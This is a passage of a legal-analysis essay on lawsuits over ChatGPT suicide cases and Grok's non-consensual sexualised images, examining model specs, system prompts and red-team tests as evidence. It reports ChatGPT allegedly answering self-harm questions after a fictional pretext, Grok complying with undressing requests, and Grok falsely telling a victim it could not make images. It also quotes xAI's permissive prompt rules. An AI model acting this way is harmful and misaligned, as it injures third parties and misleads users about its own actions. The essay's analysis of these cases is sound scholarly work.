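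The family had already pleaded that Adam's use was foreseeable. They quote Altman saying that teenagers use ChatGPT "as a therapist, a life coach" and that "we haven't figured that out yet". After OpenAI's filing, their lawyer objected that the company had "no explanation for the last hours of Adam's life", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*.

OpenAI's claim that the use was unforeseeable looks very weak because its own Model Spec contains sample replies to a user who asks about suicide methods and to one who says he might kill himself. Like a warning on a tyre, the ban in OpenAI's terms may not excuse the company if it could have designed the product more safely. The clause about sources of truth seems irrelevant because the family's complaint is not that ChatGPT's information was false.

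The misuse defence is stronger where Adam got around a refusal. ChatGPT once resisted a question and gave him crisis resources, then answered after he said he was building a character. But the family alleges that ChatGPT had just suggested fiction as a reason for asking. If the chat logs confirm this, OpenAI will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the pretext.

Causation is probably OpenAI's best defense. A long history of suicidal thoughts makes it harder to say what would have happened without ChatGPT, but under California's "substantial factor" standard, that history does not by itself rule out causation. The 100 referrals help both sides. They show that a safeguard was working, but also that ChatGPT had repeatedly responded to signs of a crisis before it allegedly gave harmful answers. Because OpenAI pleaded misuse as at least a partial cause, it can also ask a jury to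 reduce any award instead of rejecting the claim.

### The San Francisco cases

Seven more suits over GPT-4o followed in November 2025. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes one, brought in Los Angeles over the death of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin. The age checks and parental controls that the Raines want would not have protected him, because he was an adult.

California lets one judge manage related cases from different counties. In February 2026 the San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) left the coordination trial judge to consider whether to include another case. The claimants' lawyers had already told the court to expect many more, as OpenAI noted in *An update on our mental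 health-related work* (2026). By December 1, 2026, 33 cases were before Judge Ethan Schulman. They are separate from the suit over a shooting at Florida State University and from the states' suits against OpenAI.

The coordinated claims vary widely. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, had no history of mental health problems, according to his family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law. They allege that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, his father said the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. If that account is right, a rule about refusing requests for methods would not have helped much, and his family may need to challenge how ChatGPT talks to children in general.

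Two other claimants, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, survived what their lawyers call AI-induced psychosis. The Model Spec's ban on encouraging self-harm is barely relevant to delusions, so Hill and Works will need other evidence of what OpenAI foresaw.

Another coordinated case concerns Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Like the woman suing xAI over Grok, Adams was harmed through someone else's conversation with a chatbot. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, OpenAI failed to halt a parallel suit involving her son's estate.

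### Product or service

OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. Strict liability, which doesn't require proof of fault, applies to products, so a court that accepted this argument would dismiss the strict liability claims that ChatGPT was defective. The negligence claims could still proceed, because service providers also owe a duty of care. A patient injured by a careless surgeon, for example, can sue without showing that the operation was a product.

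OpenAI's view has some merit. Instead of receiving a copy of the model, customers send messages to OpenAI's computers, which generate a new reply each time, and the company can change the system at any time. The Raines answer that OpenAI designed and sold ChatGPT as a "mass-market product and/or product-like software". Millions of people use the same model, which makes it unlike the individual care a surgeon gives a patient.

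Each side's documents contain material the other could use. In the May 2024 draft, OpenAI compared its assistant to a "talented, high-integrity employee", which fits the view that ChatGPT is a service. But a single rulebook for every conversation also resembles a product's specification. The Raines accuse OpenAI of practising psychotherapy without a licence and refer to ChatGPT's "therapeutic services". Claimants may plead alternative theories, but OpenAI could fairly cite that phrase as support for treating ChatGPT as a service.

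Judge Conway's distinction between an app's design and the ideas it conveys offers a compromise. To apply it, Schulman would have to decide whether an instruction such as "never change or quit the conversation" counts as design or as an idea the app conveys.

If the families lost their strict liability claims, they would have to prove carelessness, without the shift in the burden of proof that *Barker* allows. They could also lose the use of later safety improvements as evidence. California normally bars claimants from using such improvements to prove negligence, but its Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that this bar does not apply to strict liability for a defective product. That could matter here because OpenAI (2025) issued a new Model Spec five days after the Raines amended their complaint. OpenAI later added principles for teenagers, including extra care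 with "requests to keep secrets about unsafe behavior".

The service argument could also hurt OpenAI, because the more the company stresses a continuing relationship with its users, the easier it is to argue that reasonable care included responding to what its systems detected. K.G.M. won her damages from Meta and Google on negligence claims alone.

Schulman could rule on the service argument when deciding a demurrer, California's version of a motion to dismiss. If he accepted the argument, the negligence claims could still proceed to discovery and trial. On December 1, KQED said the families were still learning whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

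### Will developers publish less?

OpenAI chose to publish the Model Spec to explain how it shapes its models and to invite public criticism, and it keeps dated versions online. This made the Raines' work easier. Their lawyers compared the versions line by line. They also quoted OpenAI's frank statement that a model might cause harm by giving self-harm instructions, and treated it as an admission. Another developer's lawyers might reasonably conclude that their client should publish less.

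Keeping its rules private would give a developer limited protection, because claimants whose cases reach discovery can demand them. Published rules help a claimant write a complaint detailed enough to survive an early challenge and get to discovery, and they can attract lawsuits that nobody would otherwise have brought. Published rules can also contain promises. OpenAI notes in its account of the Model Spec that the document includes public commitments about how the company trains and deploys its models. A user could sue over a broken commitment, much as the claimants in the YOLO case sued over a promise to unmask harassers.

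Developers have good reasons to keep writing rules, though. OpenAI's best reply to the charge that it deliberately abandoned suicide prevention is the Model Spec, which bans enabling self-harm and includes a sample refusal. Without a dated document, the company would have to rely on its staff's memories. OpenAI also explained the February 2025 revision in writing, as a commitment to "intellectual freedom", which gives a jury an alternative to the family's theory about engagement. That explanation is self-serving, and internal emails could contradict it, but the company would be in a worse position if it had recorded no reasons.

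California law already takes a sensible approach to an organisation's own safety rules. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), a case about a police car that hit another driver, the state's Supreme Court held that jurors could consider the police department's rules as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, of what due care required. Under that approach, a developer that sets itself a higher standard than the law demands can still argue that falling short of it was reasonable.

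A rule is good evidence of care only if the developer can show that it trained the model to follow the rule, tested whether the model did, and acted on the failures. A score of 73.5% in realistic conversations would weaken even an excellent rule about suicide as evidence of care. If courts focus on the gap between the rule and the model's behavior, developers will have a reason to improve their models, not just to hide their rules.

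The greater danger may be that developers write more vaguely. A developer could keep publishing broad principles but leave out the examples, the ranking of rules and the admissions about what its models still get wrong. Courts could reduce that temptation by treating a candid statement of risk as evidence that the problem was foreseeable, and then judging separately what the developer did about it. That would still help families like the Raines, who need to prove foreseeability, without treating OpenAI's candor as proof that it was careless.

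## Grok's published instructions and the image flood, 2025 to early 2026

The Raines rely on OpenAI's Model Spec, which guides training. Jane Doe relies on a system prompt that xAI published for Grok. She quotes it as evidence that the company permitted altered pictures like the one of her. The quotation helps her only if that prompt governed the system that made the picture and different wording would have changed the result.

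### What xAI told Grok

xAI started publishing its prompts in May 2025, after Grok had brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. At the time, xAI and Anthropic were among the few major AI companies to do so, according to The Verge's *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*.

Grok 4 had "no meaningful safety guardrails" when xAI released it that July, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post from the blog AI Lab Watch. xAI apparently added instructions against misuse to the system prompt in late August. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), a safety document dated August 20, describes them as a "basic refusal policy". A user of the code-sharing site GitHub, pre63, in *Safety Instructions*, posted a copy that dates from December 9, 2025 or earlier. In it, xAI told Grok to:

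- refuse requests that show "clear intent" to engage in any of twelve listed activities
- "assume good intent" and avoid worst-case assumptions without evidence, since "'teenage' or 'girl' does not necessarily imply underage"
- "not enforce additional content policies"
- treat "fictional adult sexual content with dark or violent themes" as unrestricted

The copy seems reliable on the second point because Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"* quoted the same words in January 2026 from xAI's GitHub page, which xAI had last updated two months earlier.

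The Ars Technica headline overstates what xAI wrote. The first of the twelve activities xAI banned was creating or distributing child sexual abuse material (CSAM), including fictional depictions. xAI told Grok only that two words did not prove someone was underage, since they can also describe a nineteen-year-old. A wrong guess about age in a short story produces a bad story, but when the request comes with a photograph of a real girl, it produces an abusive image of her.

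For an adult such as Doe, the omissions look more important. None of the twelve activities covers sexual pictures of real adults. xAI had also told Grok not to enforce additional policies, so little besides its training or a filter would have caused the model to refuse such a request.

Doe herself quotes a later prompt, for Grok 4.1, which xAI released on November 17, 2025. *Grok 4.1 Beta*, a page of unofficial documentation, reproduces a shorter policy for this model. xAI told it not to help users who were "clearly trying to engage in criminal activity". Unless the prompt included contrary instructions elsewhere, the model had "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content". The policy no longer included the word "fictional" or the sentence about "teenage" and "girl".

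Doe alleges that xAI "expressly programmed" Grok with this line to make any adult sexual content a user requested (Hendrix, 2026, *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy*). That goes further than the wording, because the line was a default that other instructions could narrow, and the ban on helping criminals still applied. But xAI made no exception for pictures of real people, and the ban would protect them only if Grok recognised the request as a crime.

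A separate group of minors relies on the "good intent" wording, according to *LCHB Files Class Action OBO Minor Victims* (2026), an announcement by their law firm, Lieff Cabraser. The two groups of claimants are therefore quoting different prompts. Both prompts seem to have been public in January 2026, but this does not prove that either was in use when Grok made a particular picture.

### Whether the instructions reached the image tool

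These prompts went to a text model, while a separate system makes the pictures. xAI calls the image tool Grok Imagine, and *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* says the image generator paired with Grok at the time was Aurora. In the Grok 4.1 prompt, xAI gave the text model one tool for generating images and another for editing pictures already in the conversation. To generate an image, the text model writes a detailed description and passes it to Grok Imagine. xAI's April *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) still lists only text as the model's own output and describes image generation as a tool available on grok.com and x.com.

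The content policy could therefore affect whether the text model passed on a request and how it worded the description. The published text does not indicate that the image generator also received the policy. xAI may have given Grok Imagine its own instructions or filters. The rules for the image tool in the Grok 4.1 prompt covered incorrect information, hate speech and violence, but did not mention sexual images of real people.

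The connection is weaker for the Grok 4 prompt. xAI told that model it could edit images and should ask for confirmation before generating one, but the tools listed in pre63's copy include an image search and no image generator. The minors would need to show that the model given the "good intent" line also sent requests to Grok Imagine.

Neither copy is labeled as the prompt for Grok's public account on X, which posted the picture of Doe, though the unofficial documentation lists x.com among the places where Grok 4.1 ran. xAI also keeps its instructions in more than one file. Doe will probably need the company's deployment records to show which text, if any, the account was using on January 2 and 3.

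xAI did allow its business customers to be stricter. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the company placed a safety prompt before every conversation, and customers could add restrictions of their own, "such as prohibiting the model from generating adult content". So xAI had considered a ban on adult content and treated it as an option for others to choose. On its own public account, nobody but xAI could make that choice.

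### From "spicy" mode to the paywall

xAI introduced a feature called "Spicy Mode" in the summer of 2025. It permits partial adult nudity, according to Insurance Journal's *Chatbot Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026). Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has said Grok is supposed to allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", as R-rated films do (IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* quotes the remark). A rule limited to imaginary adults would have protected Doe if xAI had enforced it.

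On December 29, X launched an initially free feature that let users alter pictures by asking Grok, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*. Two days later, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on top. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times analysis (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), found that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images between December 31 and January 8, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

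People mostly called on Grok in replies to other people's posts. For *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between December 25 and January 1. Of the mentions that were replies, 97.5% came from someone other than the original poster. At least a quarter of all mentions asked for an image. A stranger who used Grok to alter a woman's photograph, as Doe describes, was therefore using it in a common way.

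On January 3, the day Doe found her picture, X's safety team responded to nearly a week of complaints by blaming users for prompting Grok to produce CSAM and reminding them that X could suspend their accounts. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) noted that the team did not apologize for how Grok worked. X limited image generation to paying subscribers on January 8, or January 9 according to some reports.

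X announced broader limits on January 14. Grok's public account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The limits did not apply to Grok's own app and website.

AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that by January 13 and 14, fewer than 10% of the account's images showed people in minimal attire, down from about half in Bouchaud's sample. Grok's app and website could still produce much more explicit images, including full nudity and sexual acts.

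Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), published on February 3, describes how nine reporters asked Grok for sexualised pictures while warning it that the subjects had not consented. The six men and three women had submitted fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January, according to Particle.news' *New Tests Find Musk's Grok Still Generates Non-Consensual Sexualized Images*, which adds that systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused comparable requests.

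With so few prompts, the fall from 82% to 67% could be chance. The reporters also chose the prompts themselves, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. The comparison with other companies is more useful to Doe, because it suggests that a general-purpose image tool can refuse such requests. The tests are also relevant to the "clear intent" standard in the Grok 4 prompt. When a user states that the person in the photograph objects, a model hardly needs a worst-case assumption to identify the problem.

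### Counting the images

Doe's *Class Action Complaint* cites 4.4 million images in nine days, of which 41% to 65% were sexualised. CyberScoop's *Grok undressed victims file class action lawsuit against xAI, Elon Musk* traces the total to the New York Times, which is also the source of the 41% figure. The 65% comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that studies online abuse. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the group's counts. Genevieve Oh, an independent deepfake researcher, made a third estimate for Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

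| Study | Images examined | Method | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 525,000, from January 1 to 7 | Two AI models, one to find women and one to find sexual imagery, with manual checks of a selection | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
| CCDH | Random sample of 20,000, from December 29 to January 8 | AI-assisted analysis | Men, women or children in sexual positions, in revealing clothing such as swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual | 65%, or 3.0 million of 4.6 million |
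| AI Forensics | 20,000, from December 25 to January 1 | Google's Gemini model, with a manual check of 100 images | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | 53% |
| Oh | The account's posts over 24 hours, January 5 to 6 | Analysis by one researcher | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | About 6,700 an hour |

The 41% and 65% figures measure different things, so the range between them is not a margin of error. The newspaper counted only images of women and aimed for a conservative figure. The CCDH counted images of everyone, over a period two days longer and with a larger total. Applying its 65% to the newspaper's 4.4 million images gives about 2.9 million, slightly below the CCDH's own estimate. Because Doe is suing on behalf of women, the 41% is the better figure for her case.

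The studies agree more closely on daily numbers than on percentages. The newspaper's estimate works out at about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day, Oh's at about 160,000 sexualised images and the CCDH's at about 270,000. TechSpot's *Grok generating thousands of AI undressing deepfakes every hour* (2026) reports that Oh put the sexualised share of Grok's images at 85%, far above the other studies' figures. The studies may therefore disagree mostly about how many other images Grok was making.

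None of these figures account for consent. The CCDH said it had not examined the original photographs or the prompts, or determined whether anyone had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. A user's own selfie, edited at her request to show her in a bikini, would count the same as an image of Doe, and so would a picture of an imaginary woman in one. One woman might also appear in dozens of pictures. The studies are good evidence that Grok made sexualised images on a huge scale, but they can't show how many people have a claim like Doe's.

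The estimates for children rest on far fewer images. The CCDH found 101 sexualised images of likely children in its sample, from which it estimated a total of about 23,000. Sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes about age would add to the uncertainty. Bouchaud's manual check, which covered an earlier period and used a different definition, found 30 images of young women or girls in minimal attire among 20,000. Some of the children appeared to be under five.

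The dates also limit how Doe can use the totals. She found her picture on January 3, the fourth day of the surge, so Grok probably made most of these images after hers. The totals help show the scale of harm that a safeguard might have prevented, but they are weaker evidence of what xAI knew when Grok altered her photograph. To show that, she needs reports from before January 3 or warnings from inside the company.

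### Does changing the instructions change the output?

xAI has twice blamed Grok's behaviour on its instructions. In May 2025 it attributed the "white genocide" replies to an unauthorised change to the prompt. In July, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages, the company blamed several instructions, including one that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The software developer Simon Willison (2025) pointed out on his weblog that this text did not appear in the history of prompts that xAI had published. A claimant therefore cannot treat the published files as a complete record of what Grok received.

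xAI also used prompts as a remedy that July. Grok 4 had been searching for Musk's opinions before giving its own, and when asked its surname it had found an internet joke and answered "MechaHitler". The company added an instruction that answers must come from Grok's "independent analysis". It also told Grok not to rely on outside sources about its own identity, and later added the words "even when asked", as Willison recorded. Presumably the first version had not fully worked.

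These explanations are convenient for xAI, since a bad sentence in a prompt is easier to fix than a badly trained model, and in May the company could blame whoever had changed the prompt. Willison quotes another developer, Ian Bicking, who objected that a small change to a system prompt could not push other companies' models into racism. Willison added that if the change did have that effect on Grok, xAI must have taken a much looser approach to model safety than other companies. This seems right, but it does not rule out the prompt as a cause. A badly trained model and a bad instruction can both contribute to the same output, and California's "substantial factor" test does not require Doe to choose between them.

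Tests that change only the prompt are better evidence than a company's account of its own accident. *Grok 4 Without Guardrails* (2025), by the security company SplxAI, reports such a test, run within days of Grok 4's release. SplxAI tried the same attacks on the model with no security instructions, with basic instructions of the sort an ordinary software company might write, and with more detailed instructions. With none, Grok scored 0.42% on safety. With the basic instructions it scored 98%, and the detailed ones added little, as CyberScoop reported.

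The effect is very large, but SplxAI sells a tool for strengthening prompts, so it had a reason to want a dramatic result, although it reported that its own detailed version barely improved on the basic one. The attacks also tested text rather than images, and the score depends on which attacks the company chose. Still, the experiment is close to what Doe's theory requires, since the same model behaved very differently after someone gave it a few sensible instructions.

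xAI published a smaller and more precise comparison in the Grok 4 Fast card. The company used MASK, a set of 1,000 questions that tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when someone pressures it to lie. The prompt then in use contained no explicit instruction against deception. xAI added three sentences telling the model who had built it, to answer factual questions truthfully, and to remind users of the truth if they asked for something incorrect.

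| Version of Grok 4 Fast | Dishonest answers without the added lines | With them |
|---|---|---|
| With reasoning | 47% | 21% |
| Without reasoning | 63% | 54% |

The instruction removed more than half of the dishonest answers when the model reasoned, writing out intermediate steps before it answered, and about a seventh when it did not. xAI had noticed something similar with refusals, where it saw Grok 4 "explicitly reasoning over the policy". Prompts thus seem to work best when the model reasons before it answers. If the account on X answered image requests without reasoning, a stricter prompt might have achieved less than SplxAI's figures suggest.

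xAI's evidence on refusals is incomplete. The company reports that putting its policy in the system prompt "greatly reduces" harmful answers, and that Grok 4 then answered at most 1% of prohibited chat requests in its tests. It gives no figure for the same model without the policy, so outsiders can't calculate the effect. Despite those test results, the AI Lab Watch post reports that in the week after xAI published its claims, Grok still responded to a plain request for instructions for making the nerve agent sarin, though it later stopped.

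The evidence that instructions matter is fairly strong for text models but thin for images. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) appeared six weeks before the flood and reports tests that used the production system prompt, but neither it nor the cards for Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast include tests of image generation or editing. xAI lists filters that reject requests for CSAM, but the Grok 4.1 card gives error rates only for the biology and chemistry filters.

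The timing of the flood also suggests that the prompt was not its main cause. The permissive wording seems to have been in place by November, but the surge came at the end of December, when X launched the editing feature and Musk promoted it. Unchanged wording cannot by itself explain a fourteenfold increase in images. It could still have been one of the conditions that made the flood possible, because an instruction about sexual content does little damage until users can easily edit other people's photographs.

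The mid-January restrictions are the closest thing to an experiment on images. The share of pictures showing minimal attire fell from about half to under a tenth in roughly two weeks, which is hard to explain by retraining alone. But the paywall had also changed who was using the feature, and public anger may have changed what they asked for. X's announcement described what users could no longer do, but not whether xAI had rewritten a prompt, added a filter or done both. Grok's app and website continued to produce explicit pictures, which suggests that the restrictions on X came from how xAI deployed the tool there rather than from a change in what the image generator could produce.

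xAI could fairly easily test whether the wording of Grok's instructions mattered. It could submit a few hundred requests to alter photographs of consenting adults to the versions of Grok and Grok Imagine that were live on January 2. It could then replace the line about adult sexual content with a ban on sexualising real people and submit the same requests again, with reasoning on and off. If refusals rose sharply, Doe would have good evidence that one sentence could have made a difference. If they barely changed, her case would depend more on the missing filter. She cannot run the test herself because only xAI has the old models and prompts.

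## The system prompt as a design defect: claims against xAI, 2026

Doe's suit is one of three private suits in which people pictured in Grok's images claim that xAI designed a defective product. Ashley St. Clair, an influencer and the mother of one of Elon Musk's children, sued on January 15, 2026, eight days before Doe. Three teenagers from Tennessee sued on March 16. Doe and the teenagers quote xAI's system prompts, but neither case depends on the prompts alone.

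### Who is suing, and for what

According to Baldocchi's *Defective by Design*, St. Clair alleges that Grok made sexual images of her at users' request, including some that showed her as a child. She says Grok promised to stop when she asked but then generated many more, and that her X account could no longer earn money. A chart in *Elon Musk's xAI sued again*, a post on the AI lawsuit blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, lists twelve claims in her amended complaint. They include strict liability for a defective design, a manufacturing defect and missing warnings, as well as negligence, public nuisance and defamation.

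Doe's *Class Action Complaint* describes a similar exchange. When she complained to Grok about the picture, it replied that it had not made the picture and could not generate or edit images. Hendrix points out that chatbot replies like these are unreliable, so neither exchange proves what xAI knew. But they do suggest a design flaw that has little to do with the system prompt. People could complain to Grok about a picture, but xAI had apparently given it no way to act on the complaint.

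KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026) reports that three more people have joined Doe as plaintiffs. An Ohio woman alleges that Grok posted at least six altered images of her within two days. A New Jersey man found two altered versions of a shirtless photograph he had posted. A South Carolina woman, suing as Roe, alleges that her father used Grok to make sexual images from pictures of her as a child. Doe's original complaint made eleven claims, including one for public nuisance.

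The Tennessee case began in December 2025, when an anonymous Instagram user warned one of the teenagers that someone she knew was circulating sexual images of her and other girls. He had allegedly made them from ordinary photographs, including one from a school dance. Police arrested him later that month, according to Law360's *Grok Makes Child Abuse Images For XAI's Profit, Victims Say* (2026). The teenagers allege that he used another company's app that ran on xAI's model. Two more girls, whose abusers allegedly used Grok itself, have since joined the case, according to their lawyers at Lieff Cabraser. The amended complaint names a second developer, Stability AI.

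The teenagers' *Class Action Complaint* had thirteen claims. Three rest on federal law against child sexual abuse material, under which the teenagers seek at least $150,000 per violation. They must prove for these three that xAI knowingly produced, distributed or possessed the images. Their defective design claims do not require proof of knowledge, which could matter if xAI argues that no employee knew what its computers had generated.

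xAI has said little in public about the allegations. When Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026) asked about Doe's suit, the company sent an automated email that read "Legacy Media Lies."

### The dispute over Texas

The reported rulings so far have mostly concerned where and how the cases should proceed. xAI moved St. Clair's case to federal court and sued her in Texas for breaking X's terms of service. Those terms require federal suits against X to be filed in the Northern District of Texas, although X has its headquarters in another district, as Fortune (2026) noted. St. Clair called the countersuit "jurisdictional bullying", according to Law360's *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings Corp* (2026).

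In January, a federal judge in New York refused to order immediate restrictions on Grok and asked why St. Clair's case should not go to Texas (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI’s Removal*, 2026). By July, he had refused to delay the transfer while she asked an appeals court to intervene (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images*, 2026). In August, xAI asked the Texas court to let its own suit against her proceed (Law360, *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*).

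Doe's group has done better. In July, Judge P. Casey Pitts let its members keep their names secret. xAI then argued that the three X users in the group had each clicked "Got it" twice on notices about new terms, KQED reported. Their lawyers replied that xAI had produced no screenshots of the sign-up screens, and that the New Jersey man had joined in 2009 under terms that did not bind him to later changes. On September 28, Pitts refused to transfer the case to Texas or pause it, Law360 reported. By early December, no court appears to have ruled in any of the three suits on whether Grok's design was defective.

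The choice of court could affect the result. In California, once Doe shows that Grok's design caused her injury, xAI must prove that the design was not defective. A Texas statute requires the claimant to prove that a feasible safer design would probably have prevented the injury or significantly reduced the risk, without substantially impairing the product's usefulness. St. Clair pleaded her case under New York law, which also weighs a product's usefulness against its danger. If the Texas court applied Texas law instead, she would have to prove that a safer design for Grok met the statute's test, and xAI holds most of the evidence.

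### The safeguards they say xAI left out

Doe and the teenagers list many of the same safeguards, but only some could have stopped xAI's system from producing a harmful picture.

| Safeguard | In Doe's complaint | In the teenagers' complaint | Could it have stopped the picture? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Yes | Yes | Yes, by making sexual images less likely |
| Expert attacks on the system before release | Yes | Yes | Only if xAI fixed what the experts found |
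| Training on human feedback | No | Yes | Yes, by making refusals more likely |
| Request filter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stricter system prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the model followed it |
| Output classifier | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Matching against known abuse images | No | Yes | Probably not, if the picture was new |
| Watermark | No | Yes | No, but it could show viewers that the picture was artificial |
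| Ban in the terms of service | No | Yes | Only if the user obeyed it or xAI enforced it |
| Reports to the authorities | No | Yes | No, but an early report might have stopped later ones |
| Quick removal after a complaint | Yes | Yes | No, but it could have limited the audience |

Doe alleges that filtered data, test attacks by experts, request filters and output classifiers would each have prevented the pictures, but she does not allege that changing the system prompt would have.

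The teenagers acknowledge that xAI prompted Grok not to create child sexual abuse material, but predict that the instruction "will inevitably fail" if the model can make any sexual content. In their view, an image generator can be safe for children only if its developer prohibits all sexually explicit images. That seems too strong, because a classifier could reject pictures of people who look young, though it would make mistakes. Their argument is also risky for their design claim, since xAI could reply that they want it to sell a different product.

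### Is an instruction part of the product?

xAI could object that a system prompt is a piece of writing, and that courts do not impose strict liability for the ideas in a text. The mushroom hunters lost their case for that reason. But they had read the encyclopedia and relied on it, whereas users do not consult a system prompt for information. It works more like the settings on a machine. xAI writes the prompt once, its software adds it to each conversation, and it can change what Grok produces. If a court can treat a landing chart as a product because pilots use it as a tool, it should have less difficulty with an instruction that controls software.

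Doe claims that Grok is the product and the prompt is one of its parts, as the set screws were part of William Greenman's lathe. So she also doesn't have to argue that the prompt is a product by itself.

Judge Conway's ruling on Character.AI is a more serious problem for Doe, because it excludes product claims about ideas and expression. xAI could call its sentence about adult sexual content an editorial policy on what Grok may depict. Doe's best answer is that she wants a narrower rule against sexualising photographs of real people without their consent. That rule would depend on whose photograph the user had supplied, not on any idea the picture conveyed. xAI could adopt it and still let Grok make erotic pictures of imaginary adults.

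Doe objects mainly that xAI did not include a particular sentence in Grok's system prompt. That should not defeat the claim, since design cases often concern a missing part, such as the child-resistant mechanism on a lighter. But it makes causation harder to prove, because Doe cannot test an old version of Grok the way an engineer can test a modified lighter.

It is also uncertain which version of the prompt was in use. Doe cites a file whose name indicates it was for Grok 4.1's "thinking" mode, so she will need to show that Grok's account on X was using that mode. The teenagers cite a Grok 4 file labelled "v8". They also plead that Grok did not change substantially between its release and its use. This is a standard allegation about physical goods, but it fits poorly with a prompt that had apparently reached its eighth version.

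A negligence claim avoids most of these difficulties because it concerns xAI's conduct, and a company can write instructions carelessly whether or not they count as a product.

### What other companies do

Doe and the teenagers argue that xAI fell below the standard of its industry. Learned Hand considered how much such a standard should count in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs had lost two coal barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed the weather warnings. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but Hand held the tugs' owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

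An industry's custom is therefore evidence of reasonable care, but it does not settle the question. Doe's argument is easier than the barge owners' because she says xAI failed to do what its competitors were doing. If those competitors filter sexual images and still attract customers, xAI will struggle to argue that filtering is impossible or would ruin the product, though it could still persuade a jury that its precautions were reasonable.

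Industry practice can also matter in strict liability. In *Kim v. Toyota Motor Corp.* (2018), the family of a man injured in a pickup truck complained that the truck lacked electronic stability control. The California Supreme Court held that jurors could sometimes hear about industry practice, because it may help them decide whether a design struck a reasonable balance between safety, cost and usefulness. But a maker cannot escape liability merely by showing that its competitors sell equally dangerous products.

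The evidence of industry custom is much stronger for filters than for prompts. Doe cites OpenAI and Google documents on filtering training data, and a Google document on filtering requests. She concedes that neither company publishes its system prompts, and relies on unspecified reports that the prompts contain detailed instructions against sexual deepfakes. Reuters' tests do not help, because they do not show whether a prompt, training or a filter made the rival systems refuse.

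The teenagers also cite recommendations from organisations such as Thorn, a child-safety charity, and NIST, a US government agency that publishes voluntary technical guidance. These recommendations are useful evidence of foreseeability because they show what experts advised, but they are weaker evidence of what companies did. The teenagers acknowledge xAI's instruction against child sexual abuse material, so they overstate their case by alleging that xAI used none of the industry's standard methods.

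xAI can reply that being less restrictive was the point of the product. It launched Grok in 2023 with a promise to answer "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". Its competitors may refuse erotic images partly to protect their brands, and a company is not careless just because it serves customers they turn away. This is a reasonable defence of pictures of imaginary adults. It is much weaker for pictures of real people who have not agreed, where the competitors' caution protects someone other than the customer.

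The marketing also makes it hard for xAI to say it overlooked the risk. On July 24, 2025, eleven days before xAI launched Grok Imagine, an employee wrote publicly that the company "urgently" needed people for its safety team. Musk later defended "spicy" mode by comparing it to the contest between VHS and Betamax videotapes, which the teenagers interpret as a reference to the wider choice of pornography on VHS. A jury might infer from these remarks that xAI knew it needed more safeguards and saw a commercial advantage in sexual content. But in those remarks, neither the employee nor Musk mentioned altering photographs of strangers.

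### People who never used Grok

Neither St. Clair nor Doe made the requests they are suing over, but that is unlikely to defeat their product claims. California extended strict liability to bystanders in *Elmore v. American Motors Corp.* (1969), after a car's drive shaft allegedly came loose and the car hit another. The court thought bystanders deserved even more protection than buyers, who can at least inspect a product or choose a different one. New York also allowed a bystander to recover in *Codling v. Paglia* (1973), after a car with allegedly defective steering crossed into oncoming traffic.

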